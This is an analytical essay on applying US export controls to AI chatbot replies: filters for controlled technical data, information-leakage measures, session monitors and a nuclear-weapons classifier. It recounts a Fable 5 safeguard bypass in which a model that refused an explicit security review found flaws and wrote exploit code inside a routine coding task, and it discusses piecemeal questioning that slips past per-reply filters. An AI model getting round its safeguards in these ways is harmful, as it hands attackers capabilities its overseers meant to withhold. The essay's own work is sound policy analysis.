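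A Brazilian engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa might ask a coding assistant for a program controlled under the EAR. Showing the engineer the source code is an export to Brazil. Supplying only the compiled program is not, although sending that file to São Paulo could be. Coding assistants normally show their source code, so the stricter rule for source code will usually apply.

Governments have had trouble drawing these lines too. According to Scientific American, US rules treated encryption products as munitions in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration loosened many of those controls later in the decade. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software". According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the wording was so broad that it also covered people who report vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. Katie Moussouris,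 Luta Security's chief executive, served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Code can also carry controlled information that isn't software. In an invented example, a program contains the line `run(a=12, b=0.4, c=60)`, and the user says that one result in five fails its check and asks why. The model works out from the program's other equations that `b` should be 0.7. The three numbers are the settings of an oven that hardens the collar of the torpedo valve, and one collar in five has been cracking, but nothing in the exchange reveals this. The useful part of the reply is a single number, which may be exactly what the factory needs to make the part.

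A filter can just as easily flag harmless code. A programmer writing a video game might name a variable `torpedo_speed` and set it to whatever value makes the game fun. A filter that relied on names would flag this code while letting the oven example through.

### Engineering help

In the oven example, the controlled item existed before the conversation. An engineering assistant can also create controlled information partway through a task, because current models can do original design work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

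In a hypothetical case, the company behind the greenhouse heater wants to reduce the leak in its civil valve, which loses 3 millilitres of water a day. An invented entry on the Commerce Control List covers production know-how for valves that leak less than 1 millilitre a day, but nobody at the company has heard of it. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, simulates 200 collar angles and finds one that reduces the leak to 0.8 millilitres.

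That angle is "peculiarly responsible" for passing the threshold, so it is probably controlled technology. The request was honest, and no entry covered the product when the work began, so a filter on the request would have found nothing. A filter on the result could catch the angle only by comparing 0.8 with the figure in the entry, and nobody looking for signs of harm would think to do that.

### Fiction

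Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a naval mechanic assembles the torpedo valve while arguing with her brother. If the model invents plausible steps, the scene contains no technical data, because made-up steps aren't required to build a real valve. But putting real steps in dialogue doesn't change whether they count as technical data, because a reader can still copy them out.

The two scenes might read equally well. To tell them apart, a filter would need accurate information about how the valve is assembled, which a developer may not want to store in it. The fictional frame also makes the request seem less harmful, since most people who ask for such scenes are writing stories.

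Fiction should still be easier to handle than code, because a story rarely needs correct numbers. A model can write that the mechanic "turned the collar until it felt right" with almost no loss to the novel, but the same vagueness would ruin a debugging answer. Safe-completion training therefore suits fiction well, though it works only if the model identifies which details to leave out. A model that has learned to be vague about explosives may still give precise details about valves.

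### The Fable 5 bypass

A dispute over ordinary-looking code work led to the June 2026 export order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Anthropic showed their report to Moussouris, who says that Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but did similar work as part of an ordinary coding task. Anthropic confirms that the model found a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

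Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June on a call with White House officials about another matter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. The export order arrived that evening, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

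Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

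The government's side called the bypass serious. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said it got through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays another report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the officials never raised this when discussing the bypass.

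Anthropic called it routine defensive work. The company tested weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Moussouris argued that defenders constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that no developer could remove this ability from a model without making it worse at defensive work. TechSpot (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had also reviewed the research, saw "some valid findings but no unique capabilities". SC Media describes an open letter he led, in which security specialists asked the government to lift the order.

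Anthropic has the better evidence about what the Amazon report contained. It made the comparison with other models itself and chose to show the report to Moussouris, but Stamos reached the same conclusion. In the account reported by Rozenshtein and Tom's Hardware, Sacks doesn't name any result that a weaker model couldn't match.

The government's concern is more persuasive when applied to what the report didn't test. Weaker models will match a result when the flaws are already known or easy to find, so comparing models on those flaws can't show whether the same technique would also have reached the difficult vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

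Moussouris was right that blocking the behaviour would hinder defenders, though wrong that nobody could block it. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". In September Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits, so part of what prompted the June order is now permitted. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as its predecessor's.

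The dispute concerned software vulnerabilities, not weapon designs, so it is no evidence of how often Fable 5 would reveal weapons data. It does show that content a developer was trying hard to guard can get through as part of routine work, and there is no obvious reason why weapons data would be different. Repairing a filter for weapons data would probably be harder. For cyberattacks, Anthropic already had a category and a report full of examples, and it could run the code to see whether an exploit worked. A developer trying to block technical data on torpedo valves is unlikely to have any of these.

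Anthropic's best argument is that one more model able to find a software flaw adds little danger if eight others can find it too. That argument also wouldn't apply to export-controlled data, because an unpublished torpedo procedure stays controlled even if eight other models can reproduce it.

### Information gathered in pieces

According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers needed several manual steps to combine the model's output into finished test scripts. This is a problem for any filter that judges one reply at a time, because each reply may be harmless even if the combined result isn't.

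Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the questioner has learned instead of whether any one reply was forbidden. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the questioner gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm measures how far the questioner's belief has moved. Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps the leakage low for someone whose belief has risen from 0.1% to 0.9% but is still almost certainly wrong.

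Suppose a rival factory knows that the correct collar angle for the torpedo valve is one of ten, and thinks them equally likely. It asks five routine questions about metals, seals and water pressure. Four of the answers each rule out two angles, and the fifth rules out one more. Using natural logarithms, no answer leaks more than 0.03 by itself, but together they take the factory from 10% to certainty, a leakage of 2.3. A filter that allowed up to 0.1 per reply would pass all five.

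Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. Small language models acted as the questioner, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 screened both questions and replies. When one of these models gathered answers in pieces, leakage on biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method, and it set off the filter about a third as often. On chemistry the difference for that questioner was too small to be reliable, but a second questioner did clearly better with pieces on both subjects. The models and the filter are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, though the arithmetic of the collar angles still holds.

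To guarantee safety against this kind of questioning, a developer would have to limit the total expected leakage over a given number of questions. Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that withholds replies at random, and does so more often when a reply could leak more. In a simplified version, if a reply would leak 2 units and the limit on expected leakage is 0.5, the filter withholds it three times out of four. A plumber asking about a dripping heater would be refused just as often, because the filter can't tell who is collecting information. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with such a guarantee loses some usefulness.

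Leakage only partly matches export law. If technique D for making product X is controlled by itself, one reply that reveals it can complete the violation, even if the reader never learns the other four techniques. Leakage is also zero for a reader who already knew the answer, but the definitions of controlled information make no exception for prior knowledge. The measure is most useful in the disputed case where no single piece is controlled but the combination might be.

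### Monitors that read whole sessions

A monitor has to read more than one reply to notice a collection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system asks Claude whether the whole conversation so far may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and why. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

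On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for blocking, but it is easier to accept when flagged conversations are only queued for review.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier. If neither classifier has instructions about export-controlled data, they could agree perfectly while missing all of it. The method also assesses one conversation at a time, so it could miss someone who spreads techniques A to E across five conversations. A review of the whole account might catch that, but not if the person uses two accounts or two companies' chatbots.

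Long agent sessions make monitoring more important. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work by itself. An agent may read hundreds of files and write its results into others, so controlled information can end up in a file that never appears in the chat. A filter that checks only messages to the user would miss it.

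False alarms also add up over a long session. If a filter has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping each harmless step, a session of 500 such steps has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. Interruptions probably lower an agent's performance. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and that the same model scored 60.9% with the looser Mythos safeguards.

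A long session can also help a filter, because it contains more of the facts that determine export status. The line with the three oven settings reveals nothing by itself, but the agent may also have opened a drawing titled "torpedo valve, collar" and an invoice with an address in Brazil. A monitor that reads the whole session will connect these documents to the number 0.7 only if someone has built it to look for the item and the recipient.

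## Building a filter that recognises export status

To build a monitor that could connect the oven setting with the torpedo valve, a developer would need six things:

1. a written policy that turns the control lists into instructions a model can follow
2. examples of text that experts have labelled under that policy
3. a model to learn from the examples
4. facts about the recipient, such as nationality and location
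5. a way to check whether the information is already public
6. a test set that the model has never seen.

The model is the easiest of the six to obtain. Anthropic's method of training a classifier from a written constitution could in principle use an export policy instead, and many capable models are free to download and retrain. The other five are harder to obtain, and the law restricts some of them.

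### From the control lists to a decision

A developer can't just paste the control lists into the policy. An entry for product X gives the 400 MHz threshold but doesn't identify techniques D and E as the ones that let a factory exceed it. The policy would have to identify such techniques for every entry. The people who know which techniques matter mostly work for the companies that make the products, and those companies have good reason to keep that knowledge secret.

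If an expert labels the dorrin valve paragraph simply as "controlled", the model learns an answer that is wrong for some readers. It would be better for the expert to record separately which entry the paragraph falls under, whether the information is "required" and whether it has been published. Ordinary software could then combine those answers with the reader's country to determine whether the reader needs a licence. For the heater valve, a Russian needs one but a Canadian does not. If the government changed the rule for Canada, the developer could edit one line of the software without retraining the model.

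Splitting the decision into steps lets errors accumulate. If the system is right 90% of the time at each of three steps (identifying the entry, judging "required" and checking publication), and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Some errors wouldn't matter. For example, if the EAR are the only rules to consider and the paragraph is on an open website, choosing the wrong entry usually makes no difference.

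The publication check is better at confirming that information is published than that it is unpublished. Finding the same paragraph in an open journal settles its export status under the EAR, but finding nothing might mean either that the information is unpublished or that it is in a book the search didn't cover. A search for similar wording could also match a reply that gives the oven setting as 0.7 to a published page that gives it as 0.4, although the number is the only part that matters.

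### What automated classification achieves

Alotaibi and colleagues directly tested language models on export decisions. They took descriptions of 50 research projects from a British public funder's website, including each project's title, abstract and partners. A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool judged whether each project should be subject to export control. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 the same question, first without help, then with the UK Strategic Export Control List, and finally with a checklist based on the university's own procedure. The first two rows of the table are averages over five wordings of the question.

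| What the model received | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3.3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| The question and the UK control list | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| A five-step checklist | 86.0% | 83.7% |

Giving the models the UK list made almost no difference, but the checklist added about 13 percentage points for each model compared with the question alone. The checklist starts with whether anything will leave the UK and whether anyone involved intends a military use. The UK list comes only at the fourth step, followed at the fifth by exemptions such as public-domain information. The gain from the checklist is encouraging for a developer who plans to divide the decision into parts.

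These percentages are consistent with a test on only 43 projects, probably because the researchers set aside seven ambiguous ones. The officer had labelled 16 of the 43 as controlled, so a model that always answered "not controlled" would have scored 63%. With the checklist, GPT-4o missed two of the 16 controlled projects and wrongly flagged four of the other 27. On a sample of this size, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Its 86% score may also overstate its accuracy, because the expert had helped to refine the checklist after seeing the models' mistakes.

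When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reconsider 11 wrong answers, it corrected four. But they asked only about answers they already knew were wrong, and nobody using a working filter would know in advance which answers to recheck. GPT-4o also reported steady confidence of between 82% and 92% on ambiguous cases. Alotaibi and colleagues count this stability in its favour, but if a filter reports high confidence on cases an expert finds unclear, its confidence scores can't be used to pick out the cases that need human review.

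The researchers also changed the partners on one project while leaving its technical description alone. Adding King Saud University in Saudi Arabia changed both models' answers from "not controlled" to "controlled", while adding the University of Amsterdam changed neither. Alotaibi and colleagues treat this as possible bias. The new answers aren't necessarily wrong, since the destination can decide whether a licence is needed. The explanations are more worrying, because in them the models reclassified the same technology as dual-use once the Saudi partner was added, and a partner's nationality can't put a technology on a control list. Separate labels for the technology and the recipient would make this confusion easier to spot.

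Both models are now old. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a mid-2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8. The institute asked the model to assign Commerce Control List codes and gave it a tool for reading the regulations. The model recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a picture alone, and correctly classified a chip-making machine even though the researcher had mistyped its name. It also combined the list with definitions from elsewhere in the regulations, as a human classifier has to do.

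The institute used only a few questions and reports no accuracy rate. It noticed that the model sometimes relied on hints, because a short description tended to give exactly the figures needed to find the right entry. In a real application, those figures might be deep in a manufacturer's datasheet. The institute recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security run a pilot with more realistic material. It also argues that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model saves no labour if a person must check every answer.

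*Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) found that few licensing authorities had announced any use of AI. Its most concrete example is a South Korean system that makes a first classification of items for nuclear power plants and research reactors. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a tool that suggests Commerce Control List codes for a product and leaves the choice to a specialist. Neither description includes an accuracy rate.

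### A product and a paragraph

These tools mostly classify things that somebody has already described. An exporter supplies a name, a datasheet and perhaps a letter about the intended use, and the tool looks for the matching entry. But a filter on a chatbot's reply may first have to work out that "fit the collar" refers to a valve, and which valve, before it can look for an entry. It must then decide whether the paragraph contains what is "required", and a correct code for the valve doesn't settle that. Brockmann and Héau say that technology is often particularly difficult to classify, even for authorities that have the exporter's paperwork.

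Software that reviews documents for secrets is closer to what a filter needs, because it classifies text. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes a free system that sorts documents into seven categories, including "confidential", which includes military and weapons-system documents. Dobrovolskyi built it by retraining Qwen 3.5, a downloadable Chinese model, on 78,358 examples. The system runs on the user's own computer because uploading a secret document to a cloud service for checking can leak it.

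The system recognised all 100 confidential documents in its main test and raised false alarms on 2% of the harmless ones. Four commercial models from 2025, given the same instructions but not retrained, raised false alarms on 22% to 63% of them. Searching with 48 fixed text patterns matched none of the confidential documents. This is good evidence that retraining helps and that searching for fixed patterns is nearly useless for this task.

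Dobrovolskyi's result is weak evidence that a filter could recognise real secrets. All 100 confidential documents were synthetic, because real classified documents are unpublished, and a second test on 500 real-world documents included none in this category. The model may therefore have learned only what invented secrets look like. Dobrovolskyi's examples of confidential content also include "top secret" markings, which a chatbot doesn't add to its replies.

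One part of Dobrovolskyi's training would transfer well to an export filter. The training data included 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe and 2,500 safe ones that looked dangerous, to stop the model from relying on surface features. An export filter could learn from the three anonymous oven settings as a controlled example that looks safe, and from the video game with a variable called `torpedo_speed` as a safe example that looks controlled.

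### The nuclear weapons classifier

The closest working precedent is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA had begun testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believed that no leading model had been used in a top-secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

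Anthropic describes how the partners turned the government's expertise into a filter:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
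3. Anthropic's staff built a classifier from the list.
4. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated a larger set of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test.

Because the prompts were invented, the NNSA didn't have to release classified material and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

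The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% as benign.

The classifier raised no false alarms, but the test included too few harmless prompts to show that its false-alarm rate is low. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors, which gave an overall error rate of 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would therefore contain about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7% would have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging none of them (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a public chatbot, where nuclear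 weapons projects are rare, a rate that the test can't rule out would produce far more wrong flags than right ones.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some people who were only discussing events during a period of news about the Middle East. A later step, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately worrying, so they were probably easier to catch than a careful proliferator's would be. Anthropic says the classifier worked well on real conversations, but its announcement gives no miss or false-alarm rate for them.

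### Why nuclear weapons are an easier case

Anthropic suggests that other areas of national security could copy this partnership. That would probably work for parts of the Munitions List, such as missiles, but it would be harder for most of the control lists.

The nuclear classifier checks for signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon. It doesn't have to determine whether a particular dimension is correct or secret, because almost nobody has an innocent reason to ask a chatbot for help with a bomb. But engineers routinely ask about valves, coatings and sensors for legitimate work, so a filter for those subjects has to recognise controlled details rather than flag conversations by topic.

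The NNSA could also supply all the expertise needed on nuclear weapons, but several bodies share responsibility for export controls. An NNSA guidance document lists the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with some overlap. An official who understands missile guidance may know nothing about marine engines. A developer might need dozens of teams to do for the 31 headings of the two lists what one team did for nuclear weapons.

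The law on nuclear weapons is also different, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain weapons information as classified from the moment somebody creates it, a principle known as "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this holds even if the person worked it out without seeing anything classified. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the danger came from combining certain concepts for the first time, and a court temporarily stopped publication.

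Under a rule like this, a filter wouldn't have to decide whether a model's combination of public facts counts as published. It also wouldn't need the reader's nationality to recognise the information, because an American without clearance has no more right to it than a Russian does. A filter that reads only the text would have a much lower minimum error than it does for the dorrin valve.

The rule is less clear-cut in practice. The order against *The Progressive* was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The criminal offence also requires an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson think courts could readily apply the act to a model's replies, including those assembled from public sources, but this is still a prediction. Anthropic's classifier sorts conversations into worrying and harmless and doesn't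 try to apply the act. It is therefore a harm filter, in a field where harmful information and legally controlled information overlap unusually closely.

### Examples that are themselves controlled

The obvious way to teach a filter to recognise technical data about a torpedo valve is to train it on examples, but those examples may be technical data themselves. If they are, the developer exports them by sending them to a labelling company in Kenya, or by showing them to a Brazilian engineer in its own Ohio office, which counts as an export to Brazil. The developer may therefore need to restrict the work to US citizens and permanent residents, or get authorisation for everyone else.

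Licensing authorities hold excellent potential training data, since each past application pairs a description of something real with an official decision. Brockmann and Héau suggest that an authority could train a private model on its past cases, with an official still making each decision. They warn that the law may limit how far an authority can reuse exporters' information, and that cybersecurity rules add further limits. Sharing the same files with an AI company would presumably be even harder.

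Even official examples wouldn't always have reliable labels. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (August 2025) reported on a complaint that nuclear laboratories had published research in breach of export rules. The Energy Department requires an export review before staff release such documents, so whoever complained may have disagreed with the result of a review or thought the laboratories had skipped one. Invented documents can also have wrong labels. When two reviewers re-examined a sample of Dobrovolskyi's tests, they found that the label rather than the model was wrong in 15 of 25 disagreements between the two.

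The trained filter might itself become sensitive. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) warn in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* that a model can memorise sensitive training data or infer facts the data doesn't state, and that its owner may then have to give the model a higher classification. A filter that returns only a score reveals less than a chatbot, but its weights could still hold traces of the training examples. A filter precise enough to block only the correct oven setting would also confirm that setting by blocking it. A developer might therefore have to bar its foreign engineers from accessing the filter.

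Publishing a test set is the most awkward problem. Under the ITAR, posting real technical data without government approval could be a violation. Under the EAR, posting unclassified technology on an open website can make it "published" and free it from control. Publishing a test set of EAR examples could therefore make its labels wrong, as well as giving the information away. Keeping the test set private avoids these problems, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. The Law Reform Institute faced a milder version of the same choice when it withheld the categories it had tested.

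Training a filter on invented material could partly avoid the need to handle controlled information. A developer could write a fictional control list covering hundreds of imaginary products, such as "dorrin valves", along with paragraphs about making them. A model could then be trained to find the entry that applies to each paragraph, the threshold in that entry, and the technique that lets the product pass it. Companies could publish such a set and compare their filters on it.

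This would test the legal reasoning but not the engineering knowledge. A model that performs perfectly on dorrin valves may still fail to identify which step matters in casting a real turbine blade. Someone with authorised access would have to run a second test on real examples in a secure setting, and could publish only the scores. The NNSA project suggests this is feasible, at least when one agency covers the subject and has a year to work on it.

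### Export rules and safety testing

Export law can also hinder the people who test safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues examine this problem in biosecurity, where many leading experts are foreign. To test a model, an AI company tries to get dangerous information out of it, then records and shares the results. If a Canadian on the team in San Francisco reads a reply that contains controlled information, that can be a deemed export.

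Authorisation can take a month or more, while companies try to finish these tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say a company must therefore delay the model, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. They add that even American testers can't be entirely sure they are within the law. The EAR forbid Americans to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" a biological weapons programme, and a researcher might worry that getting a model to describe one would count. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but want the government to confirm this.

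The burden under the EAR is probably lighter than the San Francisco example suggests. Canada, Britain and the EU states belong to the Australia Group, so licence-free transfers to that group's members may cover many of the experts a company wants. Both departments can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a company that plans ahead might face the delay only once. The argument is much stronger for the ITAR, which have no similar provision for licence-free transfers involving biological agents, and for a company that needs a new specialist at short notice.

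OpenAI also asked for relief in a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), called for both departments to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work. These would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains", and would let companies use vetted staff without a separate licence for each. As an alternative, the letter suggests that the departments confirm that no authorisation is necessary. The letter supports the claim that the rules are an obstacle, but it comes from a company asking for an exemption and doesn't describe a test that the rules delayed.

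Bloomfield and colleagues were still calling for official guidance five weeks later. They want both departments to explain which licences suit this work and review applications on a fast track with guaranteed response times. They also propose a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, with tighter conditions than OpenAI's letter mentions. The government could limit both to people from low-risk countries, require companies to screen staff and keep records, and audit them periodically.

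The proposal is for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear testing. It would help a company check whether its filter blocks instructions for making ricin. A company that wanted a British metallurgist to test a filter for turbine engine know-how would still have to apply for a licence wherever one is required, unless the government interpreted OpenAI's phrase "other sensitive domains" very broadly.

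## Whether an AI reply is an export, and who answers for it

The British metallurgist would need a licence to test that filter only if a model's reply can be an export. Whether it can also determines how good the filter has to be. In the earlier example, a chatbot's filter missed 5 of the 100 messages that called for controlled information. If replies aren't exports, those misses break no export rule, and the developer can choose its own standard. If a controlled reply to a foreign user is an export by the developer, and honest effort is no defence, the filter has allowed up to five violations. Cutting the misses to one would be a large technical improvement, but the developer might still have broken the law.

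### Weights, access and replies

Of the three things Rozenshtein says an export rule for AI could cover, the model's weights are the easiest fit, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy. But a chatbot's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect the company's own foreign employees. Commerce removed the control list's entry for model weights, 4E091, when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

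A rule could instead cover access to the running model, which lets a user send prompts and read the answers without seeing the weights or source code, or it could cover the individual reply. If a Brazilian in São Paulo asks how to assemble the torpedo's dorrin valve and the model writes out the unpublished steps, the user has those steps, whatever the model's legal status.

A content filter can prevent an unlawful export only if the reply itself is the export. It doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights. If access to the model needs a licence, a foreign user without one isn't allowed to ask even questions unrelated to controlled technology, however well the filter works.

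### The argument that the company exports the reply

The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that existing law already covers replies. Its argument has four premises:

1. The definitions of technical data and technology cover information regardless of who or what wrote it.
2. A reply releases that information to the user.
3. The company that runs the model controls the release.
4. Civil liability is strict, so the company is responsible even if a user tricked the model.

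The institute concludes that companies whose models can write controlled information probably already have to comply with the ITAR and the EAR, whether or not they meant their models to be able to do so. It limits this conclusion to companies that develop and run their own models and don't share the weights.

The premise about authorship is strong, because the valve instructions are controlled for what they enable someone to build, and they work equally well whether an engineer or a model wrote them. The institute calls the answer under existing law a clear yes, while Rozenshtein says more cautiously that the EAR's definition "arguably" covers models' outputs. However, Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export controls developed around one party sending an identifiable item to another, whereas a model is continuously available to anyone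 who calls it. This is a serious objection to controlling access but a weaker one to controlling replies, because each reply is a particular text that goes to a particular user.

Harvard Law Review's essay, though sceptical of the June order, accepts that a reply is "obviously released to a user". The Commerce Department has long held that using software remotely is not an export, but only on the assumption that no controlled technology is transferred. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns data centre operators that remote access to controlled technology can still be an export to the user's country. A model that writes out the valve steps has transferred technology in the ordinary sense. The exclusions for public information are a better argument against calling the reply an export, but they don't protect the company if the steps are unpublished.

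Identifying the exporter is harder. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR don't explicitly define the word, but the institute thinks they use it in much the same way. The Brazilian can't be the exporter, because he is the recipient. The company decides who may use the model and which safeguards to run, so the institute assigns responsibility to it.

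The institute's reading is persuasive for a chatbot that the developer runs itself, because the developer's own system composes the reply. The developer could object that the user chose the question and that nobody at the company knew what the answer would contain. It could also point out that an email provider doesn't become the exporter of every drawing its customers attach, but an email provider only carries drawings that somebody else made.

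That argument is less persuasive when another business supplies the model's replies to the reader. Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells litigation technology, built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. If a product like Legion's showed one of those employees a controlled reply, either company might be the exporter, because Anthropic would have controlled the model and its filters while Legion would have controlled who could use the product. The exporter is even harder to identify with an open-weight model, since its developer may never see the prompt or the reply.

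### What strict liability means for a filter

Under strict liability, the government can establish a civil violation without proving that the company knew about the export or intended it. The institute says that a jailbreak therefore "would not automatically absolve" the developer. On this view, the law doesn't separate plain questions from adversarial ones the way safety researchers do. A user's clever wording would be no better a defence for the developer than a filter that couldn't recognise the controlled data.

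Strict liability may be less harsh in practice than it sounds. A company can commit a violation despite taking precautions, but officials can consider those precautions when they decide whether to bring a case and how large a penalty to seek. Criminal penalties under the 2018 export statute apply only to wilful violations, and the catch-all rules depend on what the exporter knows.

Enforcement would also be difficult. The institute notes that someone who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that investigators could find on their own, unlike someone who receives a shipment or attends a meeting. Most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs. A company that searched its logs carefully could find violations that a less careful competitor would miss. Unless officials give credit for such searches, strict liability could discourage them.

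The lack of official guidance also weakens the argument, because a company facing a penalty could say it had no fair warning. But a reply isn't lawful just because there is no guidance, so a careful company would have to treat the theory as a real legal risk, even if it expected to win in court.

### Free speech

A rule about replies restricts text, so it also raises a First Amendment question. The strongest claim probably belongs to the people who use a model to learn or write, rather than to the software. In American sanctions law, the Berman Amendment protects these users by barring the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR have no equivalent limit. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

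According to Tech Policy Press, the policy debates after the 1990s encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. That doesn't mean it can control any text. A free-speech challenge would be strongest if the government penalised a reply that only combined facts from open journals. It would be much weaker for unpublished torpedo instructions sent to a foreign military supplier, since the ITAR mainly exists to control such transfers.

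### The legal theory of the June 2026 letter

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic rested on a different theory. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

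Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export statute, allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 CFR 744.22 allows it to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

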